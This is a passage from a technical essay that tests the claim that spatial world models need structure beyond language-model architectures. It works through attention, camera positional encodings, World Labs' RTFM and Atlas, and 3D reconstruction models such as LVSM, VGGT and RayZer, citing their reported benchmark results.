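Text usually captures spatial structure only coarsely, however. "The cup is to the left of the lamp" is true of endless arrangements, but grasping the cup requires knowing its position to within a centimetre or so. The forum post *LLMs are stuck in Plato's cave* quotes Wikipedia's description of an elephant, with its trunk, tusks, large ear flaps and pillar-like legs, and notes that an artist could make a picture look much less like an elephant without contradicting the text. Researchers at Meta and New York University call text a lossy compression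 of reality, according to The Decoder. That description applies to what people usually bother to write down, though they could write down more.

Another difference is that words are discrete and the physical world is continuous (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*). LeCun explains that a language model can give a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is limited, but nobody can do the same for every possible next frame of a video. Even a grey image of 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible versions.

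The number of possibilities alone doesn't distinguish images from text, because there are even more possible texts of 1,024 tokens. Language models predict one token at a time, and a network can predict pixels in the same way. Diffusion models generate samples without listing any probabilities. LeCun's argument about noise is stronger. When wind blows through a tree, the earlier frames don't contain enough information to predict where each leaf will go, but a network trained to get every pixel right has to use some of its capacity on the leaves. Written text usually leaves out such detail. According to LeCun, this is why cutting video into tokens and predicting the next frames "doesn't work that well". Video generators have improved since he said this, so his verdict now looks too harsh if the aim is only a convincing picture.

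### Any signal can become a string

The plainest objection to Li's wording is correct. Computers store every film, game and building plan as a string of zeros and ones, just as they store the text file that lists a mesh's coordinates, and they can do so without losing anything from the file.

People on both sides of the debate accept in practice that non-text data can be turned into sequences. Moonlake's Fan-yun Sun told Latent Space that one could in principle convert all images, video and audio into bytes and train a network to predict the next byte, but he objected to the computing power this would take. World Labs also feeds sequences to its model Atlas, which it pretrained from scratch on text, images, video and 3D data, according to the website Radiance Fields. World Labs published no paper, model card or code when it announced Atlas, so outsiders can't tell how much each kind of data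 contributed.

How easily a network can learn from such a string depends on the notation. A mesh file for a cube with 1-metre sides needs eight lines for the corners and six for the faces. If the cube is turned 30 degrees about the vertical axis, the edge that ran from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0) now ends at about (0.866, 0.5, 0). Its length is still 1 metre, since 0.866² + 0.5² ≈ 1, but the digits in the file have changed, and a network that reads both files has to learn that the shape is the same. In a design language such as OpenSCAD, the same turn is a short command placed before the word "cube", and only the angle changes when the cube turns further. This notation is easier to learn from because it keeps shape and orientation separate.

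World Labs' *3D as code* (2026) relies on the same idea. The company argues that 3D files can do for space what program code does for software. A language model can sort a million numbers more reliably by writing a sorting program, which people can check and reuse, than by retyping the numbers in order. Similarly, World Labs wants a world model to write a scene as a file that designers can edit and a simulation engine can run. The alternative is a network that keeps the scene in its internal activity and generates each new frame from the history and the latest action. In such a network, kicking a ball and deleting a wall are the same type of input, although the first is an event in the world and the second is a change to the world's design.

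Comparing a scene to a program is useful for engineers, but it weakens the claim that one-dimensional signals are the problem. Code is a one-dimensional string, and language models write it very well. If a scene is like a program, a language model might write scenes too. World Labs partly anticipates this objection, calling language "an inefficient interchange format for geometry and constraints". That is true of prose, since a paragraph about a spiral staircase will be longer and vaguer than a few lines of design code, but design code is also text.

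World Labs has a better case when a scene has no short description. A typical Gaussian splat needs at least 14 numbers: three for position, four for orientation, three for size, three for colour and one for opacity. A kitchen scene with a million splats would therefore take at least 14 million numbers, which would be wildly impractical for a language model to write out digit by digit. The essay reports no experiment on how well a language model could describe such a scene in a more compact notation.

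### Generated language and the given world

Li also contrasts language, which people generate, with a world bound by physical laws, and this is another reason to think the two signals differ. In the November 2025 essay, Li extends the contrast to invented worlds, since even the most fanciful consist of objects that obey the laws defining them.

The claimed difference between words and three-dimensional structure is partly right. The word for a chair is a convention, since English speakers could have used any sound and French speakers use *chaise*. But a chair looks half as tall from twice as far away regardless of convention. That rule holds in every room, so a network that has learned it properly doesn't need to relearn it in a new one, while a network that has learned the English word still has to learn the French one.

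The contrast is less sharp as a description of training data. Things other than physics also constrain text. The text "17 × 23 =" continues with 391 whoever writes it. A record of a chess game has to follow the legal moves, and a program that divides by zero will fail whatever its author intended. People also make much of the world's video. A film cuts from a kitchen to a street from one frame to the next, cartoon characters hang in the air before they fall, and M. C. Escher's lithograph *Waterfall* shows water flowing round a loop that no builder could construct. Cartoons and detective stories both follow rules of their own, so Li could not easily use such rules to distinguish video from text.

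The two kinds of data therefore differ in how much of their content a small set of physical rules explains. Those rules explain nearly all of the footage from a camera moving through an empty house, but very little of a page of dialogue. Most of what is on the internet falls somewhere in between.

### What is possible to represent and what is easy to learn

The objections show that a string can represent a scene, but not that a network can learn about scenes equally easily from any string. LeCun gives an example from astronomy. Seen from the Earth, some planets appear to stop and go backwards, and rules that describe this motion directly are complicated. With the sun at the centre, the apparent backward motion is explained by one planet overtaking another. Both descriptions give the same positions in the sky, but the rule is easy to find only in the sun-centred one.

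Finzi and colleagues explain that the order of data can matter a lot to a learner with limited computing power, even though standard information theory counts the same total information in a picture and a 3D file whichever comes first. A graphics program can draw a chair from its mesh in a fraction of a second, but recovering the mesh from the drawing is hard, and recovering the chair's true size may be impossible. Finzi and colleagues note that language models also learn English better from left to right than in reverse. In their experiments, some orderings of the same data gave a network more reusable structure and better results on unfamiliar tasks, even though its training loss was higher. They caution that this structure need not be relevant to any particular task.

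Their results support the general principle behind Li's claim, but they do not measure how much worse a language-based model does on spatial tasks. *LLMs are stuck in Plato's cave* takes much the same position, based on intuition and without a measurement. It argues that learning about three dimensions from text may be possible with unlimited computing power, but that direct observation is far more efficient.

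The defensible version of the claim concerns how much data a network needs. Exact geometric rules link every view of a scene to every other, and a network given a flat sequence of patches has to learn those rules and which patches belong together. Ordinary prose has no comparable rules, so there is good reason to expect a spatial inductive bias to save data. Geometry alone doesn't establish how large the saving would be, or whether a network already trained on a billion videos would still benefit.

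## Which components language and spatial models can share

A model with a spatial inductive bias can still use an existing kind of network. Fei-Fei Li expects generative models for language and for space to share many components. Johnson wants to keep the transformer because he thinks nothing in it is specific to sequences of words. If he is right, engineers could keep most of the network and change only how it encodes each token's position.

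### Attention works on a set

Johnson told Latent Space that every operation in a transformer block either handles each token separately or is permutation equivariant. Permutation equivariance means that shuffling the input tokens shuffles the outputs in the same way and changes nothing else. As a formula,

Attn(PX) = P · Attn(X)

where X holds the token vectors, one per row, and P is a matrix that reorders the rows.

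In a three-token example of attention, "herbivores", "eat" and "plants" have the one-number vectors 0, 1 and 2, and each number serves as its token's query, key and value. The score between two tokens is the product of their numbers. For "eat", the scores are 0, 1 and 2, which softmax turns into weights of about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The weighted average of the values is 1.58. The same calculation gives 1.00 for "herbivores" and 1.85 for "plants".

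Reversing the sentence to "plants eat herbivores" reverses the earlier list of outputs, giving 1.85, 1.58 and 1.00. The output for "eat" is still 1.58 because the network adds the same three terms in a different order. Without position encodings, the network can't distinguish the subject from the object.

In general, reordering the tokens with a permutation matrix P turns the table of scores S = QKᵀ into PSPᵀ. Softmax works on one row at a time, so the table of weights A becomes PAPᵀ. The values become PV, and the output is PAPᵀPV = PAV, because PᵀP is the identity matrix.

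### The causal mask carries order

Johnson's remark that only the position encoding gives tokens an order is true of the attention operation, but not of most language models. In those models, a causal mask hides later tokens, so each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it.

With the mask, "eat" in "herbivores eat plants" averages over "herbivores" and itself, which gives 0.73. In "plants eat herbivores" it averages over "plants" and itself, which gives 1.73. Word order now changes the output, although no token has a position encoding.

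Trained networks make use of this. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) removed the positional encodings from causal language models and found that they stayed competitive with standard ones across several datasets, model sizes and text lengths. The researchers suspected that the network estimates how many tokens come before each one. It could do this by, for example, giving every visible token equal weight, so that the first token's share would be a half at position 2 and a tenth at position 10. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) used a causal transformer with random, untrained weights and random input vectors. A probe could still read off the tokens' positions, and did better with more layers, so some information about order comes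 from the mask alone.

So Johnson overstated his case, but his practical point holds. Engineers can change the mask without changing the rest of the network. Image encoders usually omit it, so every patch can attend to every other. A model that generates video frame by frame also has an order in time, because later frames depend on earlier ones.

### From word positions to patch positions

The usual position encoding in current language models is rotary. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. If R_m is the rotation for position *m*, the score between a query at position *m* and a key at position *n* is

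(R_m q) · (R_n k) = q · (R_{n−m} k)

so only the distance between the two tokens counts. At 10 degrees per position, tokens 5 and 8 turn by 50 and 80 degrees, and tokens 105 and 108 turn by 1,050 and 1,080. The difference is 30 degrees in both cases. Other pairs of numbers rotate faster or slower, which lets the network register both short and long distances.

For an image, designers rotate some of the pairs by the patch's column and the rest by its row. The encoding then marks the patch directly below another as one row down and no columns across. Video models can rotate a third group of pairs by the frame number. Splitting the pairs this way is a small change to the language model's method, and it works well within a single picture.

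Encoding a position by its place in the image doesn't help much across images. *G-ray* (2026) points out that most image encodings assume positions in different images share the same scale, but they often don't. A point ten columns to the right of centre lies in one direction through a wide-angle lens and another through a zoom lens, and turning the camera changes the direction again.

### Telling the network where the camera was

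A common solution is to attach a ray to every pixel. The ray is the line from the camera through that pixel into the scene, and six numbers describe it, three for the camera's location and three for the direction. For a camera at the origin that looks straight ahead, the central pixel's ray has location (0, 0, 0) and direction (0, 0, 1). If the camera slides 0.2 metres to the right, the location becomes (0.2, 0, 0) and the direction stays the same. A variant called Plücker coordinates replaces the location with a quantity that has the same value at every point on the ray.

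A drawback of rays is that someone has to choose the origin of their coordinates. Moving the origin from the first camera to the door changes the coordinates even though nothing in the room has moved, and the network has to learn to ignore the change. Early language models had a similar problem with absolute word positions.

Li, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Cameras as Relative Positional Encoding*, compared the available ways of avoiding this and added their own. (The first author is Ruilong Li, not Fei-Fei Li.) Two earlier methods, CaPE and GTA, work much like rotary encoding but use a camera's pose in place of a word's position. If T₁ and T₂ are the matrices for two cameras' poses, the score between a token from each becomes

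q · (T₁ T₂⁻¹ k)

and T₁T₂⁻¹ is the movement that takes one camera to the other. In the example it is a shift of 0.2 metres, whether the coordinates start at the door or anywhere else. GTA applies the same transformation to the values, so the information that passes between tokens also changes from one camera's coordinates to the other's.

The new method, PRoPE, replaces T with a matrix that also describes the lens, so the encoding captures how two cameras' whole fields of view relate. For two patches of the same photograph, the camera part cancels out, leaving ordinary two-dimensional rotary encoding. A model of single images is therefore a special case of a model of many views, and both can run on the attention code that language models use.

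These encodings narrow the search for matching patches, but none of them contains the depth of the scene. When a camera slides sideways, a patch in the first picture can only match one in the same row of the second, so the network has 32 candidates instead of 1,024. To pick the right one, it still has to estimate the object's distance.

### What the geometry is worth

Li and colleagues tested the encodings by retraining LVSM, a transformer for novel view synthesis (generating an image of a scene from a viewpoint not in the input images). The networks had about 25 million parameters and the same training schedule, and differed only in camera encoding. The table gives results on RealEstate10K, a collection of videos of homes. The score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, which measures how closely a generated image matches the real one. A gain of 10 decibels means a tenfold fall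 in the average squared error.

| Camera encoding | Same lens throughout a scene | Zoom varies within a scene |
|---|---|---|
| Plücker rays | 20.48 | 19.89 |
| Location-and-direction rays | 20.54 | 20.56 |
| CaPE (relative pose) | 21.11 | 15.94 |
| GTA (relative pose) | 22.51 | 15.77 |
| PRoPE (relative pose and lens) | 22.80 | 21.42 |

With a fixed lens, PRoPE's lead of 2.32 decibels over Plücker rays means roughly 40% less squared error. But on Objaverse, a set of rendered 3D objects, the relative encoding CaPE scored 19.68, below both kinds of ray. When the researchers varied the zoom, CaPE and GTA did much worse, because neither encodes the lens. Adding each pixel's viewing direction to the input raised GTA's score back to 21.41. A relative encoding that leaves out the lens can apparently do worse than rays that include the full camera geometry in a less convenient form.

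The benefit carried over to other tasks. In one, the network received several photographs with their camera poses and had to find the photograph deliberately paired with the wrong pose. With 17 photographs, a network using Plücker rays succeeded 74.6% of the time, compared with 94.3% for one using PRoPE together with local viewing directions. Adding PRoPE to an existing depth-estimation network required changing about 50 lines of code and reduced the network's average relative error on all three test sets.

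They then trained two of the view-synthesis models with about 100 times as much computing power. Plücker rays reached 25.64 decibels and PRoPE reached 26.56. PRoPE's lead shrank from 2.32 decibels to 0.92, or from about 40% less error to about 20%. The extra computing power alone cut the Plücker model's error by about 70%, more than the better encoding did, but the encoding required almost no extra computation.

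In the literature on camera encodings, this experiment comes closest to a fair test of Fei-Fei Li's claim about flattening, because it changed only the position information and did so at two scales. The results favour a moderate version of the claim. Spatial structure helped at both scales but less at the larger one, and two scales are too few to tell whether the advantage would eventually disappear. The experiment also understates the value of spatial information, because even the weakest network received exact camera geometry. A comparison with a network given only a flat sequence of patches would probably show a larger gap.

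Later work has mostly refined the encodings. *Unified Camera Positional Encoding for Controlled Video Generation* (2025) notes that PRoPE works only for pinhole cameras, a simple model that excludes fisheye and panoramic lenses. *G-ray* keeps the rotary method but rotates by the angle of each ray instead of by row and column. World Labs has used the same approach. Its Flex4DHuman system starts from Wan 2.1, an Alibaba video transformer with 1.3 billion parameters, and replaces the position encoding with one that also covers the relative geometry of the cameras, according to BestHub's *World Labs Unveils Three 3D Generation Papers While Co‑Founder Announces Departure*. It can turn a single-camera clip of a person into synchronised videos from several cameras.

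### RTFM and its memory

World Labs first showed a full model of this kind, *RTFM* (Real-Time Frame Model), on 16 October 2025. It lets a user move a camera through a scene while the network renders each view. Like Atlas, it is an autoregressive diffusion transformer, which generates frames one at a time by denoising.

The two methods are combined because a transformer trained simply to predict the next pixels of a video soon produces images that look like noise, as Vincent Sitzmann, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explains in MIT CSAIL's *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*. Sitzmann's group developed a training method called Diffusion Forcing to keep frame-by-frame generation stable. A video model therefore can't just copy a language model's output stage, although image generators had already supplied a replacement.

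RTFM, which World Labs trained end to end on a large collection of video, converts input frames into keys and values and stores them as its only representation of the scene, without building a mesh or Gaussian splats. Language models use the same kind of store to avoid reprocessing earlier words. World Labs calls RTFM a learned renderer. It learned to produce reflections and shadows from the training videos, whereas graphics programmers write rules for them by hand. It mostly fills in between photographs when it has many of a place, but has to invent more when it has few.

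Remembering the scene takes a lot of computation. World Labs estimates that a standard video architecture would have to produce over 100,000 tokens a second for interactive 4K video at 60 frames a second. To keep the world consistent for an hour, the model would have to attend to well over 100 million tokens (100,000 a second for an hour is 360 million). The company considered this neither feasible nor affordable on the hardware of the time.

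RTFM avoids the extra computation by storing each frame with its camera pose. To draw a new view, it gives the network only the stored frames from nearby poses. World Labs calls this "context juggling". If a user leaves the kitchen, spends an hour in the garden and comes back, the system retrieves the kitchen frames, not the garden ones. It also puts two views of the red chair together in the context if the camera was in nearly the same place for both, even if they were far apart in the video. RTFM runs on a single H100, a data-centre graphics chip, however long the session lasts.

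World Labs describes the stored poses as a "weak prior". They build ordinary three-dimensional space into the model, but the model must still learn the shape and distance of everything in it. The company justifies this with the Bitter Lesson, the principle that simple methods which improve with more computing power tend to work best in the long run. The principle is a surprising one for a company whose founder says space demands entirely new approaches, and it suggests that its engineers want to build in as little structure as possible.

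Language and spatial models can both look up relevant material instead of attending to everything. Many chatbots search a collection of documents and read only the passages closest in meaning to a question, while RTFM searches its frames by location. Searching by location suits a world that stays still, and World Labs lists moving scenes as future work. If someone moved a cup in the kitchen while the camera was in the garden, the retrieved kitchen frames would show it in its old place. A memory for a changing world would therefore have to record time and deal with frames that contradict each other. World Labs reported no measurements of how closely a revisited room matches the original.

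### Atlas

Atlas, which World Labs announced in September 2026, reuses RTFM's main ideas. World Labs' *Frameboy* (2026), a post about a real-time version, describes Atlas as much larger and trained on orders of magnitude more data. RTFM was mainly for moving between existing views, while Atlas can start from one image or a caption. World Labs trained Atlas from scratch rather than starting with the weights of an existing language or video model.

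World Labs calls the posed images and depth maps in Atlas's input a spatial context, which can hold over a hundred images. A user can place two unrelated photographs a few metres apart, and Atlas generates the doorways and hallways between them. In another demonstration, the company gave Atlas a ground-level photograph of a garden and asked for an aerial view. Atlas got the garden right but made up the rest. Adding a second photograph corrected the cottage next door, and a third corrected the main house.

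One network can handle several visual tasks by treating each as a different kind of sequence, just as one language model can both translate and summarise. Photographs with known camera poses, followed by a new pose, prompt the network to generate a new view. The same photographs followed by depth maps make the task 3D reconstruction, and a caption followed by a picture makes it image generation. Google's Genie 3 takes keyboard commands instead of camera poses, so its network has to learn how a key press moves the camera.

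Human raters preferred Atlas to five video models, and their preference grew as the camera paths became more complex. This fits the idea that exact poses help most when words are least adequate. In the 3D reconstruction test, Atlas had the lowest error on six of the seven datasets, with its largest leads on indoor and object scenes. On KITTI, a dataset of street scenes filmed from a car, its error was 6.00%, against 6.02% for the best specialised model. On Tanks and Temples, one specialised model had an error of 4.0%, against 4.2% for Atlas. All these figures come from World Labs, which ran the rival reconstruction models itself, as Rubloff points out in *World Labs Announces New World Model, Atlas*.

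Atlas is weaker on motion. It can use footage from three to five phones to freeze a moment and move the viewpoint around it, but in most of the demonstrations the scene is frozen and only the camera moves. World Labs staff say it can handle some movement, such as cars in a street, and that they plan to improve this. The company also says that Atlas "aids in building" simulations in which robots handle objects, but doesn't specify how much of the physics comes from Atlas. Fei-Fei Li's claim covers both space and change, but so far the evidence that Atlas can model space is much better than the evidence that it can model change.

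The real-time version runs at up to 15 frames a second, a quarter of the rate in the 2025 cost estimate. It needs powerful graphics processors in the cloud, which World Labs admits is "not cheap" compared with rendering on a user's own device. The company opened Atlas to the public in November with a web application and an interface for developers. *李飞飞最新世界模型正式开放，我用它一句话造出重庆山城* (Zhang, 2026) describes using it to build a version of the hillside city of Chongqing from a one-sentence prompt.

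### How much of the design is new

World Labs lists many components that Atlas can borrow from language models, including the transformer, generation one element at a time, the key-value cache, and several techniques for spreading work over many machines. Its methods for denoising and compressing images come from image and video generators. The parts not borrowed from either are mostly the pose attached to each picture, the memory organised by place, and the training data.

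This supports half of Fei-Fei Li's position. Generative models for language and space share a lot, and a spatial inductive bias improves results in the controlled experiments. But it counts against her demand for entirely new approaches, at least as far as architecture goes. World Labs hasn't published results for a version of Atlas trained without poses, so outsiders can't tell how much of its performance comes from poses and how much from scale.

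Sharing a design is also different from sharing what a network has learned. Atlas shows that a transformer can model space well when it trains on spatial data from the start, but not that an already trained language model could learn to do the same, or that anything Atlas learned from text helped with geometry.

Comparisons between Atlas and multimodal language models also call for caution because their inputs differ. In the reconstruction test, Atlas received the camera poses along with the images, while multimodal language models usually get only the images. For ordinary photographs, another program has to estimate the poses first, which it can do only if the pictures overlap. A researcher who wants to know whether the language models' weakness lies in their architecture should first give them the same camera information, and PRoPE makes that experiment fairly easy to run. When Li and colleagues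 added PRoPE to CAT3D, a large image-generating model, and retrained the model, its score with three input photographs rose from 16.62 to 16.93 decibels with no extra parameters.

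## How much geometry to build into the model

Attaching a camera pose to every picture builds only a little geometry into a model. Designers can build in more by storing the whole scene in three dimensions, or they can leave out the poses and have the network infer them from the pictures. Graphics researchers started with a lot of built-in geometry, and much of the progress since 2023 has come from removing it.

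### Radiance fields and Gaussian splats

In 2020 Ben Mildenhall, later a founder of World Labs, and several colleagues introduced the neural radiance field, or NeRF, which represents a single scene as a small neural network. Given a point in space and a viewing direction, the network returns a colour and a density, which is close to zero in empty air and high inside a wall. To colour a pixel, a program follows the ray from the camera through that pixel, queries the network at many points along the way, and computes

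C = Σᵢ Tᵢ αᵢ cᵢ

where cᵢ is the colour at point *i*, αᵢ is the share of light that the point blocks, and Tᵢ is the share that gets through everything in front of it. If a ray passes through a thin red curtain that blocks 60% of the light and then hits a white wall, the pixel is 60% red and 40% white.

Training the network starts from photographs with known camera poses. The program renders the scene from each pose, compares the result with the photograph, and adjusts the network until they match. The network doesn't have to learn perspective or how near things hide far ones, because the rendering procedure already contains both. But the training has to start again for every new scene.

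Gaussian splatting, introduced in 2023, keeps the formula but replaces the network with splats, whose positions, shapes and colours the program adjusts directly. *LVSM* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) credits it with better image quality and faster rendering. Other researchers have since trained networks on many scenes to predict the splats for a new scene in a single pass. Marble, which World Labs released in November 2025, generates whole scenes of splats, along with collision meshes for physics engines.

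### What explicit geometry gives and costs

In a stored scene, a chair that the splats place by the window will still be there when the user looks away and back, and a program can compute the exact view from any camera position. Early video models did not store the scene. Campbell and Lai (2025) describe Oasis, a model that imitated the game Minecraft, in *AI Learned to Talk. Now it's Learning to Build Reality*, an article from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In Oasis, a player who turned 180 degrees and turned back two seconds later found a different landscape.

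The main drawback is the need for 3D training data, which is much scarcer than video. Campbell and Lai suggest generating videos of objects and reconstructing 3D training data from them. Hand-designed formats also leave some things out. The formula above adds up colours along a straight line and has no step for reflection, so a splat model often represents a mirror's reflection as a second room behind the mirror.

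Explicit geometry can also be wrong. World Labs warns that generated geometry may look correct but have the wrong scale or surfaces that pass through themselves. A room generated at a quarter of its real size looks right on screen, but in a physics engine, a cup falling from what should be a 1-metre-high shelf drops only 25 centimetres and lands after 0.23 seconds instead of 0.45. If the cup's handle cuts through its side, the engine may detect the cup colliding with itself and fling it across the room.

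### Drawing new views without a 3D model

Jin and colleagues removed nearly all of this structure. Their transformer, LVSM, has no splats, densities or rendering formula. It takes a few photographs with their camera poses, plus the rays for a new view, and outputs the new view's pixels. The team trained one version on 80,000 clips from YouTube videos of homes and another on renderings of 730,000 digital objects. The PRoPE researchers later used LVSM to compare camera encodings.

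The closest competing model was GS-LRM, a large transformer that predicts Gaussian splats from the same kind of input. On the home videos, LVSM scored 29.67 decibels and GS-LRM 28.10, so LVSM had about 30% less squared error. On a set of Amazon product models, LVSM led by 3 decibels, which means it had half the squared error. Jin and colleagues attribute this lead partly to shiny materials that hand-designed formats represent badly. Removing structure did not require more computing power, since a smaller LVSM trained on two graphics chips for a week scored 28.56 on the home videos, still above GS-LRM, which was trained on 64 chips.

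Jin and colleagues also built a version that first compresses the photographs into a fixed set of learned tokens and draws every view from those. It renders faster but scored only 28.58. In smaller training runs, shifting layers from the drawing half to the compressing half lowered its score from 28.32 to 26.80. The direct version kept improving when given more than the four photographs used in training, while the compressed version and GS-LRM got worse beyond eight. So even a learned summary of the scene can worsen results when the original photographs are available.

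LVSM still requires the exact location where each photograph was taken, and it produces one fixed answer, so it is better suited to filling in views between photographs than to generating a room that none of them show.

### Recovering shape and camera position

Programs such as COLMAP recover camera poses by classical geometry. They match distinctive points between photographs, then adjust all the cameras and points together until every point lines up with its position in the photographs, a step called bundle adjustment. In 2023 a transformer called DUSt3R replaced much of this process. It takes two photographs and predicts the 3D coordinates of the point shown at each pixel. Combining more than two photographs still required a slow optimisation afterwards.

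In *VGGT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to hundreds of photographs at once. Their network has 1.2 billion parameters and is a fairly standard transformer, except that its layers alternate between attention within one photograph and attention across all of them. They trained it on more than a dozen datasets with 3D annotations. On RealEstate10K, which was not in its training data, it scored 85.3 out of 100 for camera poses and took 0.2 seconds. DUSt3R scored 67.7 in about 7 seconds, and a COLMAP pipeline scored 45.2 in about 15.

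Adding bundle adjustment raised VGGT's score to 93.5, which removed more than half of the remaining shortfall and added 1.6 seconds of computation. On CO3Dv2, which VGGT had trained on, the gain was smaller, from 88.2 to 91.8. This fits the idea that exact geometry helps most with unfamiliar material, though the comparison covers only two datasets.

At ByteDance, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Anything 3*, simplified the design further. They started from DINOv2, a transformer pretrained on ordinary images, and rearranged its tokens so that some layers could compare photographs. For each pixel the network predicts a depth D and a ray with origin t and direction d, which give the point

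P = t + D · d

For a camera 0.2 metres to the right of the origin and looking straight ahead, a central pixel with a depth of 4 metres shows the point (0.2, 0, 0) + 4 × (0, 0, 1) = (0.2, 0, 4).

A model of about VGGT's size beat VGGT by an average of 35.7% in pose accuracy and by about a quarter in the accuracy of the reconstructed shapes. The choice of output also affected accuracy. On the ETH3D dataset, a network that predicted depths and rays scored 25.5 on a strict pose test, while one that predicted depths and the usual camera parameters scored 9.9. A VGGT-style network of similar size also did worse, although the paper gives inconsistent figures for the gap. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to its layers, two thirds of which started untrained. Although the network may be plain, its output format still contains the geometry of a camera.

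Their results also show how much known camera poses help small and large networks. The scores below, out of 100, combine the accuracy and completeness of the reconstructed surfaces.

| Test set | 30 million parameters, poses unknown | 30 million, poses known | 1.1 billion parameters, poses unknown | 1.1 billion, poses known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiRoom | 18.3 | 52.2 | 85.1 | 95.6 |
| ETH3D | 41.6 | 63.4 | 79.0 | 87.1 |
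| ScanNet++ | 32.3 | 53.8 | 77.0 | 79.3 |

Supplying the poses adds more than 20 points for the small network and between 2 and 11 for the large one, which has evidently learned to infer much of what the small one has to be given. The large network still benefits from the poses, which on HiRoom remove 70% of its remaining shortfall, compared with 41% of the small network's.

### Learning geometry without labels

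VGGT and Depth Anything 3 learned from labels produced by depth sensors, 3D engines and classical geometry programs. Their training data therefore supplied much of the geometry that earlier models had built into the network.

*RayZer* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) removed those labels as well. During training, the model receives a set of frames without camera poses and estimates where the camera was for each one. It builds an internal representation of the scene from some of the frames, then redraws the others from their estimated poses. Training penalizes only the differences between the redrawn frames and the real ones. A pose contains too few numbers to encode a copy of the picture, so the network can redraw the frames accurately only if its poses and its representation of the scene are consistent with each other.

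On DL3DV, a collection of real scenes, RayZer scored 24.36 decibels, while an LVSM network trained and tested with COLMAP's poses scored 23.69. On digital objects with perfect poses, LVSM scored higher, 32.34 to 31.52, so Jiang and colleagues suspect that errors in COLMAP's poses lowered its score on the real scenes. The comparison favours RayZer somewhat, because it estimated the pose of each test view from the view itself, while LVSM had to use a pose supplied to it.

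The ablations, in which Jiang and colleagues changed one part at a time, are more informative than the totals. Training failed when Gaussian splats replaced the learned representation. Feeding in the poses as plain numbers instead of a ray for every pixel lowered the score by 1.6 decibels. Reconstructing the scene before estimating the cameras lowered it to 13.31. Shuffling the frames during training lowered it by 3.8 decibels, because neighbouring frames of a video come from neighbouring positions and the network had been using that order. The one-dimensional order of the frames, which is supposed to be the wrong structure for space, therefore improved the score more than the rays did.

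Researchers have since applied single-pass methods to scenes that change. Han (2026) notes in *From 3D Vision to Multimodal Intelligence* that VGGT won the 2025 best paper award at CVPR, the main computer vision conference, and that D4RT, which recovers geometry over time, won it in 2026.

### Whether symmetry still pays at scale

The best case for built-in structure comes from networks that respect symmetry. Rotating the input of a rotation-equivariant network only rotates its output, just as shuffling the tokens only shuffles the outputs of attention. An equivariant network that has learned how a box falls when it faces north does not have to learn it again for a box that faces east, as an ordinary network might.

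Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, compared the two on 400,000 simulated sequences of solid objects falling and colliding. From the objects' positions at two moments, each network had to predict their positions at a third. One was a standard transformer. The other was a similar transformer with rotations, shifts and reflections built in. Over a thousandfold range of computing budgets, the equivariant network had about half the error of the standard one. The fitted curves were

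standard: 1.03 / C^0.268
equivariant: 0.14 / C^0.236

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training. Taken literally, they imply that the advantage shrinks from about 2.3-fold at the smallest budget to 1.8-fold at the largest, but the uncertainty in the exponents is too large to establish that it shrinks at all.

Two practical points weaken the result. Randomly rotating the training scenes, a simple form of data augmentation, made the standard transformer just as good with little data, provided it trained on the same scenes thousands of times. And two networks with the same nominal amount of computing could differ by up to ten times in actual training time, partly because the equivariant software was less efficient. On the fitted curve, ten times more computing reduces the standard transformer's error by a factor of about 1.9, so a tenfold slowdown would cancel nearly all of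 the equivariant network's advantage. Brehmer and colleagues also built some geometry into both networks by requiring each object to move rigidly, which had improved results substantially in early tests.

A later test favoured symmetry more strongly. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained networks to predict the forces between atoms and found that equivariant networks improved faster than non-equivariant ones as computing power grew, so the gap between them widened. However, *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*, a 2026 tutorial, cites work suggesting that exact symmetry may hinder scaling, and notes that the extra engineering takes up researchers' time. Brehmer and colleagues mention that the developers of a prominent protein-folding model found no benefit in equivariance and did without it.

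Atoms are also a favourable case because molecules, unlike kitchens, have no right way up. A network that has to treat an upside-down kitchen like any other can't use the fact that cups stand on tables unless it also receives the direction of gravity, as the networks in the falling-objects experiment did.

### Giving video models a memory of places

Video models have plenty of training data but tend to lose track of the scene. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *InSpatio-WorldFM* that training mainly rewards smooth continuity over short stretches, so small spatial errors accumulate uncorrected, a problem called drift. If every frame turns the room a tenth of a degree too far, the room will be 60 degrees out of place after 600 frames, or 25 seconds of film. Forgetting is a separate problem, in which the early frames drop out of the model's context and it invents the room again when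 the camera returns. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, notes that a longer video does not show that objects have kept their identities and places.

*Video World Models with Long-term Spatial Memory* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a video model that keeps an explicit record of the scene. After each batch of frames, a second network estimates the 3D position of every pixel and adds the points to a stored cloud. A filter averages the estimates from different frames and drops inconsistent points, which mostly removes people, cars and other moving things. Before the next batch, the system renders the cloud along the planned camera path as a rough guide for the model. The model also receives the last five frames for motion and a few older ones for detail.

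Wu and colleagues tested their model by moving the camera along a path and back, then comparing pairs of frames from the same position. It scored 19.10 decibels, against 12.16 for the best of three rivals, so its squared error was about a fifth as large. These results don't isolate the value of explicit geometry, because the rivals also used guidance from 3D points and the ablations removed the other two kinds of memory but not the point cloud. The method can also fail when the camera moves abruptly. In a clip of Spider-Man swinging between skyscrapers, the position estimates were so inconsistent that the filter removed much of the city along with the moving figure. Wu and colleagues did not try to solve drift.

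*InSpatio-WorldFM* combines the two approaches. Like World Labs' RTFM, it generates each view from stored pictures and camera poses, but it also receives a point cloud rendered from the new position, which Zhang and colleagues call an explicit anchor. The anchor keeps the coarse layout in place, while the reference picture supplies the texture. When they supplied the anchor from the start of training, the network relied on it too much and made too little use of the picture, so they introduced it gradually and later hid it at random. They also found that training on a small amount of synthetic data with exact poses made camera movement noticeably steadier.

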